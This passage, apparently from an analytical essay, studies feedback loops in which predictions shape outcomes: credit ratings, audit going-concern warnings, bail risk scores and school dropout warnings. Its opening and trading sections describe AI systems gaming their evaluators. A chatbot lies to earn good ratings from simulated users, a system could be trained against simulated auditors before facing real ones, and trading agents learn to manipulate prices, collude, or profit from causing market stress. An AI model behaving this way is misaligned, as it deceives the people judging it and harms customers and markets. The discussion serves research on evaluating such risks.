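Most of the simulated assessors could not learn from being fooled. The users in the booking experiment gave good ratings to a chatbot that lied, no matter how often it had lied before. A real customer would discover the lie at the airport, and the company would start getting complaints. An auditor can also ask a bank or a customer to confirm a figure, which none of the simulated users could do.

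SocioHack includes resistance from a regulator, but that regulator is unrealistically fast. In the paper's version of American drug-patent rules, the regulator's early patches resembled a 2003 law and the next ones resembled a 2013 Supreme Court decision. The simulation covered in a few rounds what took the real institutions ten years. A real loophole might stay profitable for much longer, although a real regulator can also investigate conduct that no written rule mentions.

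The trading experiments do not model detection. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained faced no regulator and no fines. Shearer and colleagues note that American and British regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating exchange rates, but their manipulator's payoff does not include fines. Someone would have to notice the manipulation before a fine could be imposed, and the traders best placed to notice it in their simulation were profiting from it.

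Institutions also differ in how easily a system can practice on them. The trading agent needed 500 episodes, and the chatbot experiments used 3,200 opening situations for each type of conversation. A trading firm or the operator of a popular chatbot could collect that much feedback quickly. Where real audits are too few, a developer could train a system against simulated auditors and then use it on real ones. The persuasion experiment offers slight evidence that this could work, since the model's skill carried over to language models not encountered in training. But an experienced auditor differs from a simulated one far more than those models differed from each other.

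## Credit ratings and market prices

People argued about whether credit ratings influence borrowing costs long before anyone trained a model on ratings. The question is hard to settle because a downgrade and the bad news behind it tend to arrive together. If the company's borrowing costs then rise, the rating may have raised them, or lenders may have reacted to the same news as the agency. Researchers can run a simulated market with and without a manipulator, but they can't do that with a real credit market.

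### Beliefs that change a market

In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false belief that makes people act in a way that makes it come true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it has lent most of it out. Someone who checked the rumour against the outcome would find it accurate.

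The investor George Soros proposed a broader theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). People in a market act on it while trying to understand it, so their beliefs about the market help shape the facts, which in turn shape their beliefs. Soros called this two-way influence reflexivity.

One of his examples was the American conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a fashionable company has 100 shares priced at $20 each and earns $1 a share. It issues 50 new shares and uses them to buy a duller company that is worth $1,000 and earns $100. The combined company earns $200 on 150 shares, or about $1.33 a share, so investors see the fast growth they expected. But the growth came entirely from the high share price, and it stops when the company runs out of large enough targets. Merton's rumour ends up true, whereas Soros was more interested in beliefs like these investors' expectations, which hold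 up for a while and then collapse.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a case in which the belief was a formula for pricing options. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula in 1973, and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, developed the theory further. The only input that is hard to observe is the share's volatility, meaning how much its price fluctuates. An options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, and its early prices often differed considerably from the formula's.

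According to MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), Black sold traders sheets of theoretical option prices calculated with the Black-Scholes formula. Traders bought options that looked underpriced compared with the sheets and sold those that looked overpriced, which pushed market prices toward the formula's. By the mid-1980s the two were close. The formula implies that all options on one share should reflect the same volatility, but since the crash of October 1987, options that pay out after a large fall have cost more than a single volatility would imply.

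MacKenzie takes this history as evidence that people's use of the formula helped to make it accurate. A more mundane explanation is that the formula was always accurate for a market with low trading costs, and trading costs were falling. The two explanations are hard to separate because trading costs fell during the same years that people were using the formula.

### The case that ratings only follow

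Sceptics can make a similar and strong argument about ratings. Investors can read most of the accounts that an agency reads, and the agency's committee has to meet before it changes a rating. Lenders may therefore have known about a company's trouble for months before the agency downgrades it. The higher interest rate and the eventual default would then have the same cause as the downgrade, and would have happened without it.

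Prices of credit default swaps provide some of the best evidence for this view. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price, called the spread, rises when traders think default has become more likely. In a 2004 study, John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White compared spreads with Moody's announcements. Spreads tended to rise before downgrades and moved little further when the downgrades were announced. Traders did react when Moody's announced that it was reviewing a rating for a possible downgrade, so the agency was giving them some new information, but less than its place in the market would suggest.

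If this were all that mattered, credit ratings would be a fairly safe ground truth, because later defaults would expose any grades a model had distorted.

### Two accurate ratings for one company

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011; journal version 2013) shows how a rating could matter even if it contained no new information. In its model, everyone can see the company's cash flow and the agency cares only about accuracy. The rating still has an effect because the company's interest payments depend on it.

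Many real loans work this way. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) describes a $2.25 billion credit line that the Walt Disney Company arranged in 2005. Disney would pay 0.115 percentage points above a benchmark rate if S&P rated it AA− or better, and the margin rose in steps to 0.30 points at BBB− or worse. A lower rating can also raise interest costs for companies without such a clause, when their short-term debt falls due and they have to borrow again.

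The feedback in Manso's model has three steps:

1. The rating sets the interest rate.
2. The owners keep paying interest while it is worth their while, and default once cash flow drops below some threshold. A higher interest rate raises the threshold, so they give up sooner.
3. The agency calculates how likely cash flow is to hit that threshold within a given period, and assigns the grade that matches.

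In equilibrium, the owners' threshold is their best choice given the agency's ratings, and the ratings are accurate given the threshold. Tougher ratings lead to earlier default, and earlier default makes tougher ratings accurate, so there can be more than one equilibrium. Manso calls the one with the highest ratings and fewest defaults the soft-rating-agency equilibrium, and the one with the lowest ratings and most defaults the tough-rating-agency equilibrium.

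Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agency has two grades and rates a company high if its risk of default is below 5%. A certain company has a 2% risk if the agency rates it high, because it can then borrow cheaply, and a 10% risk if the agency rates it low. Either rating would be accurate, since 2% is below the threshold and 10% is above it. Both ratings are also performatively stable, which means that an agency that updated on the defaults it saw would have no reason to change either one.

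Suppose there are 1,000 such companies. About 20 default if the agency rates them all high, and about 100 default if it rates them all low. Each number matches what the rating implies, so an auditor of the agency's track record would find nothing wrong in either case. The 80 extra defaults under low ratings would look like proof that the agency had been right to worry. The agency could not learn from any amount of data collected under one policy that the other would have been just as accurate, because nobody would see how those companies fared with the other rating.

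A model trained on the same records would have the same blind spot, and its test scores would be fine.

Whether a company has two accurate ratings depends on its finances. Manso checks this by assuming that the agency always gives the top grade, working out when the owners would default, recalculating the accurate ratings, and repeating the last two steps until the ratings stop changing. This leads to the soft equilibrium, while starting from the worst grade leads to the tough one. If both starting points lead to the same equilibrium, it is the only one.

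There is only one equilibrium if the interest rate is fixed, or if cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which it grows or shrinks by random percentages and doesn't tend to return to a normal level. When Manso assumed that cash flow does tend to return to a long-run average, one example had three equilibria. Bankruptcy in that example destroyed a fifth of the company's value. The expected loss from bankruptcy was close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the company's value in the tough one.

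### Large downgrades from small shocks

A company can also lose its soft equilibrium. Suppose bad news has raised the risk of default in the two-grade example to 4.8% if the agency rates the company high and 12.8% if it rates the company low. A high rating is still accurate. Then more bad news adds 0.3 percentage points to each figure. At 5.1%, the high rating is no longer accurate, so the agency has to switch to the low one, and the risk rises to 13.1%, which is 8.3 points higher than before the 0.3-point shock.

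With more grades, a rating can fall several notches at once. When the agency lowers the rating by one notch, the company's interest rate goes up, and the extra interest makes the new grade too high as well. The process stops when the grade is low enough to be accurate or the company defaults. S&P has called this a "credit-cliff dynamic". Manso shows that it can happen even when the agency makes no mistakes, so a sudden multi-notch downgrade doesn't prove that the earlier rating was careless.

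Rating agencies have found this circularity awkward. Enron, an energy company with rating-based clauses in several of its debts, collapsed in December 2001. A few days later, S&P published a report explaining why it usually ignored such clauses when rating companies: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It later corrected the report to say that ratings could reflect them. Manso argues that ignoring the clauses makes ratings inaccurate, because a company with them will default at a different time from an otherwise identical company without them.

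Moody's took another approach in 2002 and began testing whether companies could survive if all their rating clauses took effect. In its survey that year, 87.5% of companies reported having such clauses. But a company can fail the test and still deserve a high rating, because the clauses take effect only if an agency downgrades it. If Moody's responds to a failed test with a downgrade, it selects the tough equilibrium.

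### Ratings that changed for other reasons

To find out whether ratings affect borrowers, researchers need ratings that change for reasons unrelated to the borrower's finances. Moody's made many such changes in April and May 2010, when it moved American local governments from the separate scale it had long used for them to the one it used for companies and countries. The old scale measured how likely a local government was to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default. The move raised the ratings on bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion by up to three notches, and Moody's stated that this did not reflect any improvement in the borrowers. Other local governments kept their old ratings because these already matched the new scale, so researchers can use them as a comparison group.

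*Credit ratings and the cost of municipal financing* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2018) used this change and found that ratings still matter to investors and borrowers, even apart from any role in regulation. The last point is important because rules let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so these investors might want a better-rated bond without thinking it any safer.

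Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, studied the effects on the local economy. They first checked how S&P, which had always used a single scale, rated the same bonds. Its ratings of the borrowers Moody's upgraded did not diverge from its ratings of the others, so Moody's had not simply noticed a real improvement. The table shows how much more each quantity changed for upgraded borrowers than for the others. The county figures compare a county where Moody's upgraded every local borrower with one where it upgraded none.

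| Quantity | Difference after the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Moody's rating of new bonds | +0.5 notches |
| Interest rate on new bonds | −0.10 percentage points |
| New borrowing, by county | +22% |
| Local government jobs, by county | +6% |
| Private-sector jobs, by county | +3% |
| Wages and salaries, by county | +10% |

These figures come from a draft, and those further down the table deserve more caution. Oddly, total pay rose by more than either kind of employment. The effect on private jobs also shrank to about 1% when the sample included only places that Moody's rated. The journal version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), instead estimates that each extra dollar of local government spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each extra job cost $20,000 a year.

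There is some dispute about what the bond market was reacting to. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* points out that Moody's had discussed the change as early as 2002 and published the conversion method before applying it, so investors could have worked out the new rating for most bonds in advance. The paper concludes that investors were fixated on ratings rather than learning from them. This interpretation is more worrying for the question of feedback, because it means relabelling a bond can change its price without giving anyone new information.

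*The impact of rating recalibration on municipal bond yield spreads* (Kriz and Xiao, 2017) reports a result that seems to conflict with this: within the Aaa, Aa and A categories, the extra interest that borrowers paid over a benchmark rose by about 0.15 percentage points. But the upgrades changed which bonds were in each category. If a bond that paid 3.0% as an A moves into a category where the others pay 2.8%, and its rate falls to 2.9%, its issuer pays less but the category's average rises. So investors may have responded to the new ratings without fully believing them.

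Agencies rarely rate a company above its own government, so when they downgrade a country, they often downgrade companies at that ceiling too. Companies rated just below the ceiling are less likely to be affected. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compared 73 companies at or above the ceiling with similar ones below it, matched on country, year, size, debt, cash flow, exposure to government spending and other factors. In the year of the downgrade, the companies at or above the ceiling cut investment by 8.9 percentage points, from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%. The matched companies cut theirs by 2.6 points.

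The capped companies were more creditworthy to begin with, so it is hard to attribute the difference to weaker finances. According to Gillum's (2017) summary of the same study, the interest rates on their bonds rose by 0.34 percentage points more than their peers' within three months, and by 0.61 points more within six. When governments got into financial difficulty but kept their ratings, the two groups of companies did not diverge. I would want to see this comparison most in a study of this kind, though 73 companies is a small sample.

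Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found the same pattern among banks. After a country's downgrade, banks at the ceiling reduced their lending and raised their loan rates more than similar banks below it. They also did this with foreign borrowers, whose own economies had not necessarily suffered.

### Investors who watch each other

A rating can also work by helping investors predict what other investors will do. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, tested this with 230 students in groups of five. In each of 15 rounds, a student could keep 100 points or invest them in a company, which a computer played. The company started with between −400 and 200 points, and each investor added 100. If the total was at least 300, the company took a low-risk project that repaid investors 200 points with 90% probability. If it was between 0 and 300, the company took a high-risk project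 that repaid them with 20% probability. If it was below zero, the company defaulted and investors lost their 100 points.

Suppose the company starts with nothing. If three students invest, it can afford the low-risk project, and each investor expects 180 points back. If only two invest, it has to take the high-risk project, and each expects 40. So investing is a good idea only if enough others invest, as in Merton's bank.

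Every student saw a private estimate of the company's funds that was accurate to within 30 points. Half of them also saw a rating, which was A if the company's own funds were at least −31 and B otherwise. Companies that qualified for an A attracted 4.33 investors on average when students could see the rating and 4.03 when they could not, but this difference was not significant in a stricter test that compared whole sessions. For companies that qualified for a B, the rating cut the average from 0.83 to 0.40. Companies with visible ratings took the low-risk project 43% of the time, compared with 36% for companies without them, and defaults did not differ significantly.

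The ratings were inflated, because an A implied a low-risk project and some A-rated companies could not raise enough money for one. Even so, they did some good in this game by getting investors to act together. Bayona and colleagues asked the students what they expected before each decision, and found that the rating worked mainly by changing beliefs about how many others would invest. Beliefs about the company's own funds mattered less. However, the rating agency in the game was a fixed rule with no clients to please.

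### Why swap spreads can move first

These findings are compatible with swap spreads rising before a downgrade, because traders can anticipate the effect of a rating as well as the financial trouble behind it. Suppose a downgrade would add 0.60 percentage points to a company's spread solely through its effect on the company's borrowing, and traders think the downgrade is 80% likely. They will add 0.48 points in advance, and the announcement will add only the remaining 0.12. Someone who measured only the change on the day of the announcement would miss most of the rating's effect.

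The swap evidence shows that most downgrades surprise few people, but not that a company would have paid the same interest without them. The recalibration and the country ceilings are better evidence of how ratings affect borrowing costs, and they suggest a real but usually modest effect. An upgrade of half a notch saved a local government about a tenth of a percentage point, or $10,000 a year on a $10 million bond. The effect should be much larger for a company whose loans have steep rating clauses, or whose investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt.

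Most of this evidence concerns the first part of Manso's loop, from ratings to interest rates and then to borrowing and investment. Much less of it concerns the last part, from those decisions to default, and it doesn't show how many real companies have two accurate ratings.

### The borrower's influence on the agency

Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so companies can also influence the agencies that rate them. One way is rating shopping, in which a company approaches several agencies and hires the one that offers the best grade. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies is equally likely to rate a company one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high. Each agency is right on average, but the best of the three ratings is on average two-thirds of a notch too high. If agencies used rating software that a company could run on its own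 accounts beforehand, shopping would cost almost nothing.

An agency may also rate an existing client leniently. Herpfer and Maturana looked for this in loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Disney's terms show how they could measure it. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have raised its interest by up to $225,000 a year. If agencies ignored their clients' costs, they would be equally willing to make either downgrade for the same change in risk.

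When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 26%. The effect was stronger for the agencies' more profitable clients, and when the agency's own rating set the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana compared the same loan at different times, so rating shopping before the loan began can't explain the result. They also found the effect among companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which had little chance of hiding their problems from the agency.

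This looks more like inflation than the innocent alternative, which is that agencies are choosing Manso's soft equilibrium, where a high rating keeps the borrower safe. Manso argues that a small fee from the borrower is useful, because an agency that gets paid only while its client survives will prefer the soft equilibrium to the tough one. But high ratings in the soft equilibrium should be accurate, and Herpfer and Maturana found that, among companies with the same rating, those with more expensive downgrades were closer to default by a standard measure based on their debts and the value of their assets.

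Banks that made these loans seem to have known this. They charged extra interest, equal to about 6% of the average margin, when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They also sold such loans sooner, and the extra interest had shrunk significantly a year after the loan began. This suggests that the less informed investors who bought the loans bore more of the risk. S&P and Moody's later paid settlements to the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities. The settlements did not weaken the pattern in these loans, and the pattern stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

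Competition between agencies doesn't reliably help. In Manso's model, where two agencies compete to be the more accurate, only the tough equilibrium remains if the loan contract uses the lower rating, and only the soft equilibrium remains if it uses the higher one. In a sample of 50 contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. Real agencies also compete for clients. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, grew, the ratings of S&P and Moody's went up and became worse at predicting default.

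Fees may also affect ratings across whole markets. InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* reports a study that scored how well Moody's ratings separated borrowers that defaulted from those that did not. Municipal bonds, whose issuers typically pay the least, scored 0.44, companies scored 0.40, and securities backed by assets such as credit cards and mortgages scored 0.16. Fees may explain only part of the gap, because asset-backed securities are also harder to rate than the bonds of a town that can tax.

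This bias is a problem for developers because it is predictable. If a model's inputs revealed which companies are expensive to downgrade, a model trained to match past ratings would score best by learning to be slow to downgrade them, even if nobody told it about the fees.

### AI in rating and trading

Since late 2023, Moody's has sold customers a research assistant, built on large language models, that answers questions using the company's credit research. In the process that S&P Global Ratings described in 2024, a committee still voted on the rating itself. Lenders are further along in some respects. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) reported that banks' use of AI to manage credit risk was in its infancy overall, but that some banks used it to screen and score applicants and to price loans, which can affect whether borrowers default even when no rating is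 involved.

Trading firms and hedge funds had moved from simpler statistics to decision trees and neural networks, mostly to predict prices. They generally built these models themselves and kept a person involved. Some were experimenting with neural networks that could trade on their own, but good data were scarce in many markets, and the models could behave unpredictably in new conditions. In a survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some autonomous decision-making, and only 2% were fully autonomous.

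The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that if trading models gained more autonomy, they "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. It added that the models might learn to collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending it or knowing. The committee did not report any case in which this had happened.

A trading model can have an incentive to make market stress more likely. Suppose it earns $1 million in a calm month and $10 million in a month of market stress, and stress occurs in 2% of months. Its expected earnings are $1.18 million a month. If it could raise the chance of stress to 5% by trading in a way that costs $100,000 a month, its expected earnings after that cost would be $1.35 million. The $10 million comes from other people's losses, which the model's score does not include.

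However, a model would learn this slowly from live trading. With these numbers, it would take about 300 months of each way of trading, or 50 years in total, for the difference in how often stress occurs to reach twice its standard error. A model could learn much faster in a simulator, or from brief disturbances that happen many times a day. It might not need trial and error if it had read enough about past crises to work out who made money from them.

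Later experiments make parts of the warning more plausible. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to profit by moving a simulated price, though only in markets calmer than real ones. In a 2025 working paper, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that used reinforcement learning. The traders learned to compete less with each other, without communicating or being told to cooperate, and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Neither experiment tested whether a trading model would learn to cause a crisis.

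## Audit opinions and court decisions

Studies of credit ratings rarely follow a rating's effects as far as default, but some studies of auditors do. Auditors sometimes have to warn that a company may not survive, and the warning could contribute to the company's failure.

### What an auditor certifies

A clean audit opinion certifies that the accounts are fairly presented, not that the company is well run or profitable. In preparing those accounts, managers normally assume the company will stay in business and value its assets accordingly. Accountants call this the going-concern assumption. For example, a factory that will finish a half-built machine may value it at what it has cost so far, while a liquidator may value it only as scrap.

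*Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025), by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, describes how auditors must test the assumption that a company will stay in business. An auditor with reasonable doubts has to get the managers' assessment, judge whether their plans to keep the company going are feasible, and examine the cash-flow forecasts. If a material uncertainty remains, the auditor adds a separate section about it to the opinion, known as the going-concern warning. Even accurate accounts can carry this warning. If the auditor thinks that closure is inevitable and the managers disagree, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion.

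Much of the evidence comes from the managers, who have reasons to be optimistic. The people the AFM interviewed blamed past failures partly on auditors who were too close to their clients, or who looked for evidence that supported the managers' assumptions and discounted the rest. A stricter international standard applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most of the first opinions under it will appear in 2028.

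### Whether a warning causes the failure

After an auditor warns that a company may fail, lenders may withdraw credit and customers may leave. Some loan contracts also raise the interest rate automatically. But, as with downgrades, these companies are already in trouble, and many would have failed without the warning.

*Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, by Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, examines 20,773 annual records of listed American companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors issued a warning in 1,535 cases, and the company filed for bankruptcy within a year in 282 of them (18%). Among the cases without a warning, 240 companies filed, or about 1.2%. The researchers could adjust for debts, share prices, credit ratings and other public information, but not for what auditors learned from confidential documents and conversations with managers.

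They therefore assumed different amounts of private information and calculated what each would imply. They represented this information by a number u, which averages zero in the simplest version and is higher when the auditor has worse news. Its standard deviation σ measures how much auditors typically know that outsiders don't. Suppose a company has a 2% risk of bankruptcy when u is zero. News one standard deviation worse than average raises the risk to about 2.5% if σ is 0.1, to 6% if σ is 0.5, and to 15% if σ is 1. Auditors' foresight can therefore explain more of the gap between 18% and 1.2% when they have more private information.

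| Assumed σ | Average effect of a warning on bankruptcy risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +10.0 percentage points |
| 0.5 | +4.1 percentage points |
| 1 | +0.7 percentage points |

If σ is just above 1 and the private information is usually bad news, the estimate falls to 0.3 points. The data can't show which assumption is right. For the video rental chain Blockbuster in 2009, a warning raised the risk from 2.9% to 10.7% under one assumption and from 4.0% to 6.3% under another.

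Papakostas and colleagues conclude that there is evidence of a causal effect under plausible assumptions. However, they assumed that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, so their method could not produce a negative estimate. In practice, a warning might save some companies by forcing managers to raise money or sell a failing division. The pattern across companies is more persuasive, because the estimated effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which a nervous lender can hurt most. With σ at 0.5, the effect was about 12 points for companies whose debts exceeded their assets by more than a tenth, and 3 points for the others.

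Another approach compares companies that received warnings with similarly distressed companies that didn't. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* found more bankruptcies among the warned companies and attributed the difference to the warnings. The difference grew around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but not during the global financial crisis. This comparison has the same weakness, because an auditor may have warned one of two similar-looking companies after seeing worse problems inside that company.

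Bosman, in *Accountability under pressure*, doubts that the effect is strong. Bosman estimates that, in the Netherlands from 2012 to 2020, fewer than 1% of companies that received a warning went bankrupt within 12 months of the date of their accounts, and 8% did within 36 months. If these estimates are right, warnings raised the companies' average risk of bankruptcy within 36 months by at most eight percentage points. The limit for 12 months is below one point, but auditors usually report some months after the date of the accounts, so a warning has little time to have any effect.

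The American limit is looser. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* reports that 16.8% of 2,921 companies with first-time warnings entered bankruptcy within a year. The samples also differ, since the Dutch figures include many unlisted companies, whose lenders may already know them well. Some Dutch warnings may never have reached outsiders, because only 12% of the companies that went bankrupt had filed audited accounts, or a valid exemption, on time in the year before. An effect of about four points would fit both Bosman's 36-month figure and the American data.

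If warnings caused even a modest number of bankruptcies, they would make auditors look better at predicting bankruptcy than they are. In the American data, 282 of the 522 bankruptcies (54%) followed a warning. Suppose that 60 of those 282 companies would have survived without one. Without those 60 warnings, there would have been 462 bankruptcies, 222 of them (48%) after a warning. A model that advised auditors when to warn would get the same undeserved credit if its developer scored it on later bankruptcies.

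### AI on both sides of an audit

Companies use AI to prepare accounts, and auditors use it to check them. KPMG, which sells audits and advice on AI, reported in 2024 that 72% of the 1,800 companies it surveyed were using or piloting AI in financial reporting. That year, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, reported that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research. The firms also have older machine-learning tools that pick out unusual ledger entries for a person to examine.

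Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed automated tools, including AI, at the six largest British audit firms in June 2025. The firms had procedures for approving a tool before auditors used it, but they did not formally monitor how their tools affected the quality of audits. *Risk map accountancy and reporting*, from the Dutch regulator AFM, lists the risk that auditors depend too much on technology without critically assessing how it works and what it produces.

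An error is most likely to survive an audit if the company's system and the auditor's share a weakness. Suppose a bookkeeping system makes 100 errors in a year, and an audit tool with unrelated weaknesses finds 80 of them. If both instead run on the same language model, and 60 of the errors come from a type of contract that this model always misreads, the audit tool misses all 60. It finds 32 of the other 40, so 68 errors remain in the accounts. The accounts also look more accurate in the auditor's file, which records 32 errors instead of 80.

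Buying from different vendors may not be enough to prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

A company and its auditor could easily use the same model. In May 2024 PwC, one of the four largest audit firms, announced that it would give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise and also resell it to other companies. Auditor independence rules limit what a firm can sell to the companies it audits, but they don't stop an auditor and its client from buying the same model separately. The claim that sharing a model has let errors through an audit is an inference from how models behave on tests. Firms that don't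 monitor how their tools affect audits would have trouble telling whether it had happened.

Going-concern judgements may be especially exposed because they depend on forecasts. An auditor can check a past sale against a bank statement but has no such record for next year's sales. If a company's AI system writes a recovery forecast and the auditor's system rates it as plausible, the two may agree only because they learned from similar forecasts.

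### Judges who see a risk score

American courts used statistical risk scores long before language models existed, so researchers have had time to measure how judges respond. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial and whether to demand money as security. A pretrial risk score, typically based on the defendant's criminal record and current charge, estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

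In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk assessment score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have got immediate release without money bail, but about 29% did.

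Judges can also respond to a recommendation without learning anything from it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright (2023) compared Kentucky cases with and without a recommendation. Near the boundary between risk levels, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions about 40% more common. Albright suggests this is because judges who follow official advice will get less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

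In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. They were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky largely because of their age, since courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that officials may ignore predictions that conflict with their own aims.

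The most direct evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomized whether the judge saw a defendant's risk assessment. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. An experiment like this can estimate how often an assessor copies a system's answer.

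Overriding an algorithm's recommendation is a good idea only if the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information unavailable to the algorithm.

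In these studies, the effect of a score on judges' decisions ranged from almost nothing in Dane County to a substantial but temporary change in Kentucky. A developer who used first-year data to estimate judges' later reliance on a score would probably overestimate it. None of the studies involved a language model that can explain its recommendation or answer a judge's questions, so they may be a poor guide to how much such a system would influence a court.

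### Defendants whose outcomes never appear

To check a risk score's accuracy, a developer needs to know what defendants did after release. A defendant whom the judge detains can't commit a crime outside, so there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which cases get a label. Banks have the same problem with loan applicants they turned down.

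Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 60 defendants, and police later arrest 12 of them for new crimes. Releasing everyone could have led to anywhere from 12 to 52 arrests, depending on how many of the 40 detained defendants would have been arrested. Those 40 may not resemble the others, since the judge presumably had reasons for detaining them. Some of those reasons, such as a threat made in the courtroom, may not be in the data.

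A more lenient judge's records can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a second judge releases 80 out of 100 similar defendants, 20 of whom police later arrest. If the second judge releases everyone the first judge would have released, plus 20 more, then those 20 account for the 8 additional arrests. Their arrest rate is 40%, twice the rate among the first 60. The records still don't show how many of the 20 people whom both judges would detain would have been arrested if released.

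*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in judges' leniency this way to study bail in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while detaining the same number of people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm's choices replace the judges'. In Kentucky and Virginia, where judges could reject an algorithm's advice, the actual effects were far smaller.

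Selective labels can also keep a model's mistakes from being corrected. Suppose a score wrongly rates everyone without a fixed address as high risk, and judges detain them all. No data will show how they would have behaved if released, so the next model may repeat the mistake. If some judges ignore the score and release these defendants, the next dataset will show how they behaved. Risk scores would be much harder to check if judges never departed from them, though people who promote the scores tend to see such departures as a problem.

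Detention can affect the verdict as well. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), Dobbie, Goldin and Yang compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned stricter or more lenient bail judges. Release before trial lowered the chance of being found guilty by 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. People in jail may plead guilty to get home sooner. A risk score that leads a judge to detain someone could therefore raise the chance of conviction, even though the score predicts future behaviour, not guilt. Researchers have measured the effect of scores on detention and the effect of detention on convictions in different places, so the effect of scores on verdicts is inferred from combining the two.

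### Students on either side of a threshold

Schools avoid the problem of missing outcomes because a state can record whether each student graduated, regardless of what help the student got. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly a decade of such records to study Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system estimates each student's probability of graduating on time from more than 40 facts about the student and their school, then labels the student as low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first.

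A student got the high-risk label if the estimated probability plus a small margin, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. Students just above and just below this cutoff were almost identical apart from the label, so the researchers could compare them much like two groups in an experiment. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, covered 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, all from districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

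The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. If the effect is real, the warning partly prevented the outcome it predicted. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. At the threshold between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as evidence of a clear jump at the threshold, but these intervals don't support that claim.

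According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state also gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what they did in response. One school might have arranged tutoring for a high-risk student while another did nothing. The study therefore measured the average effect of a label across whatever schools did, not the effect of any particular kind of help.

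The state retrained the model every year on the five most recent groups of students with known graduation results. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores were available from 2013–14, so three of these five groups had passed through schools that could see an earlier model's output. This is a retraining loop in which the response to a label takes about five years to reach the training data.

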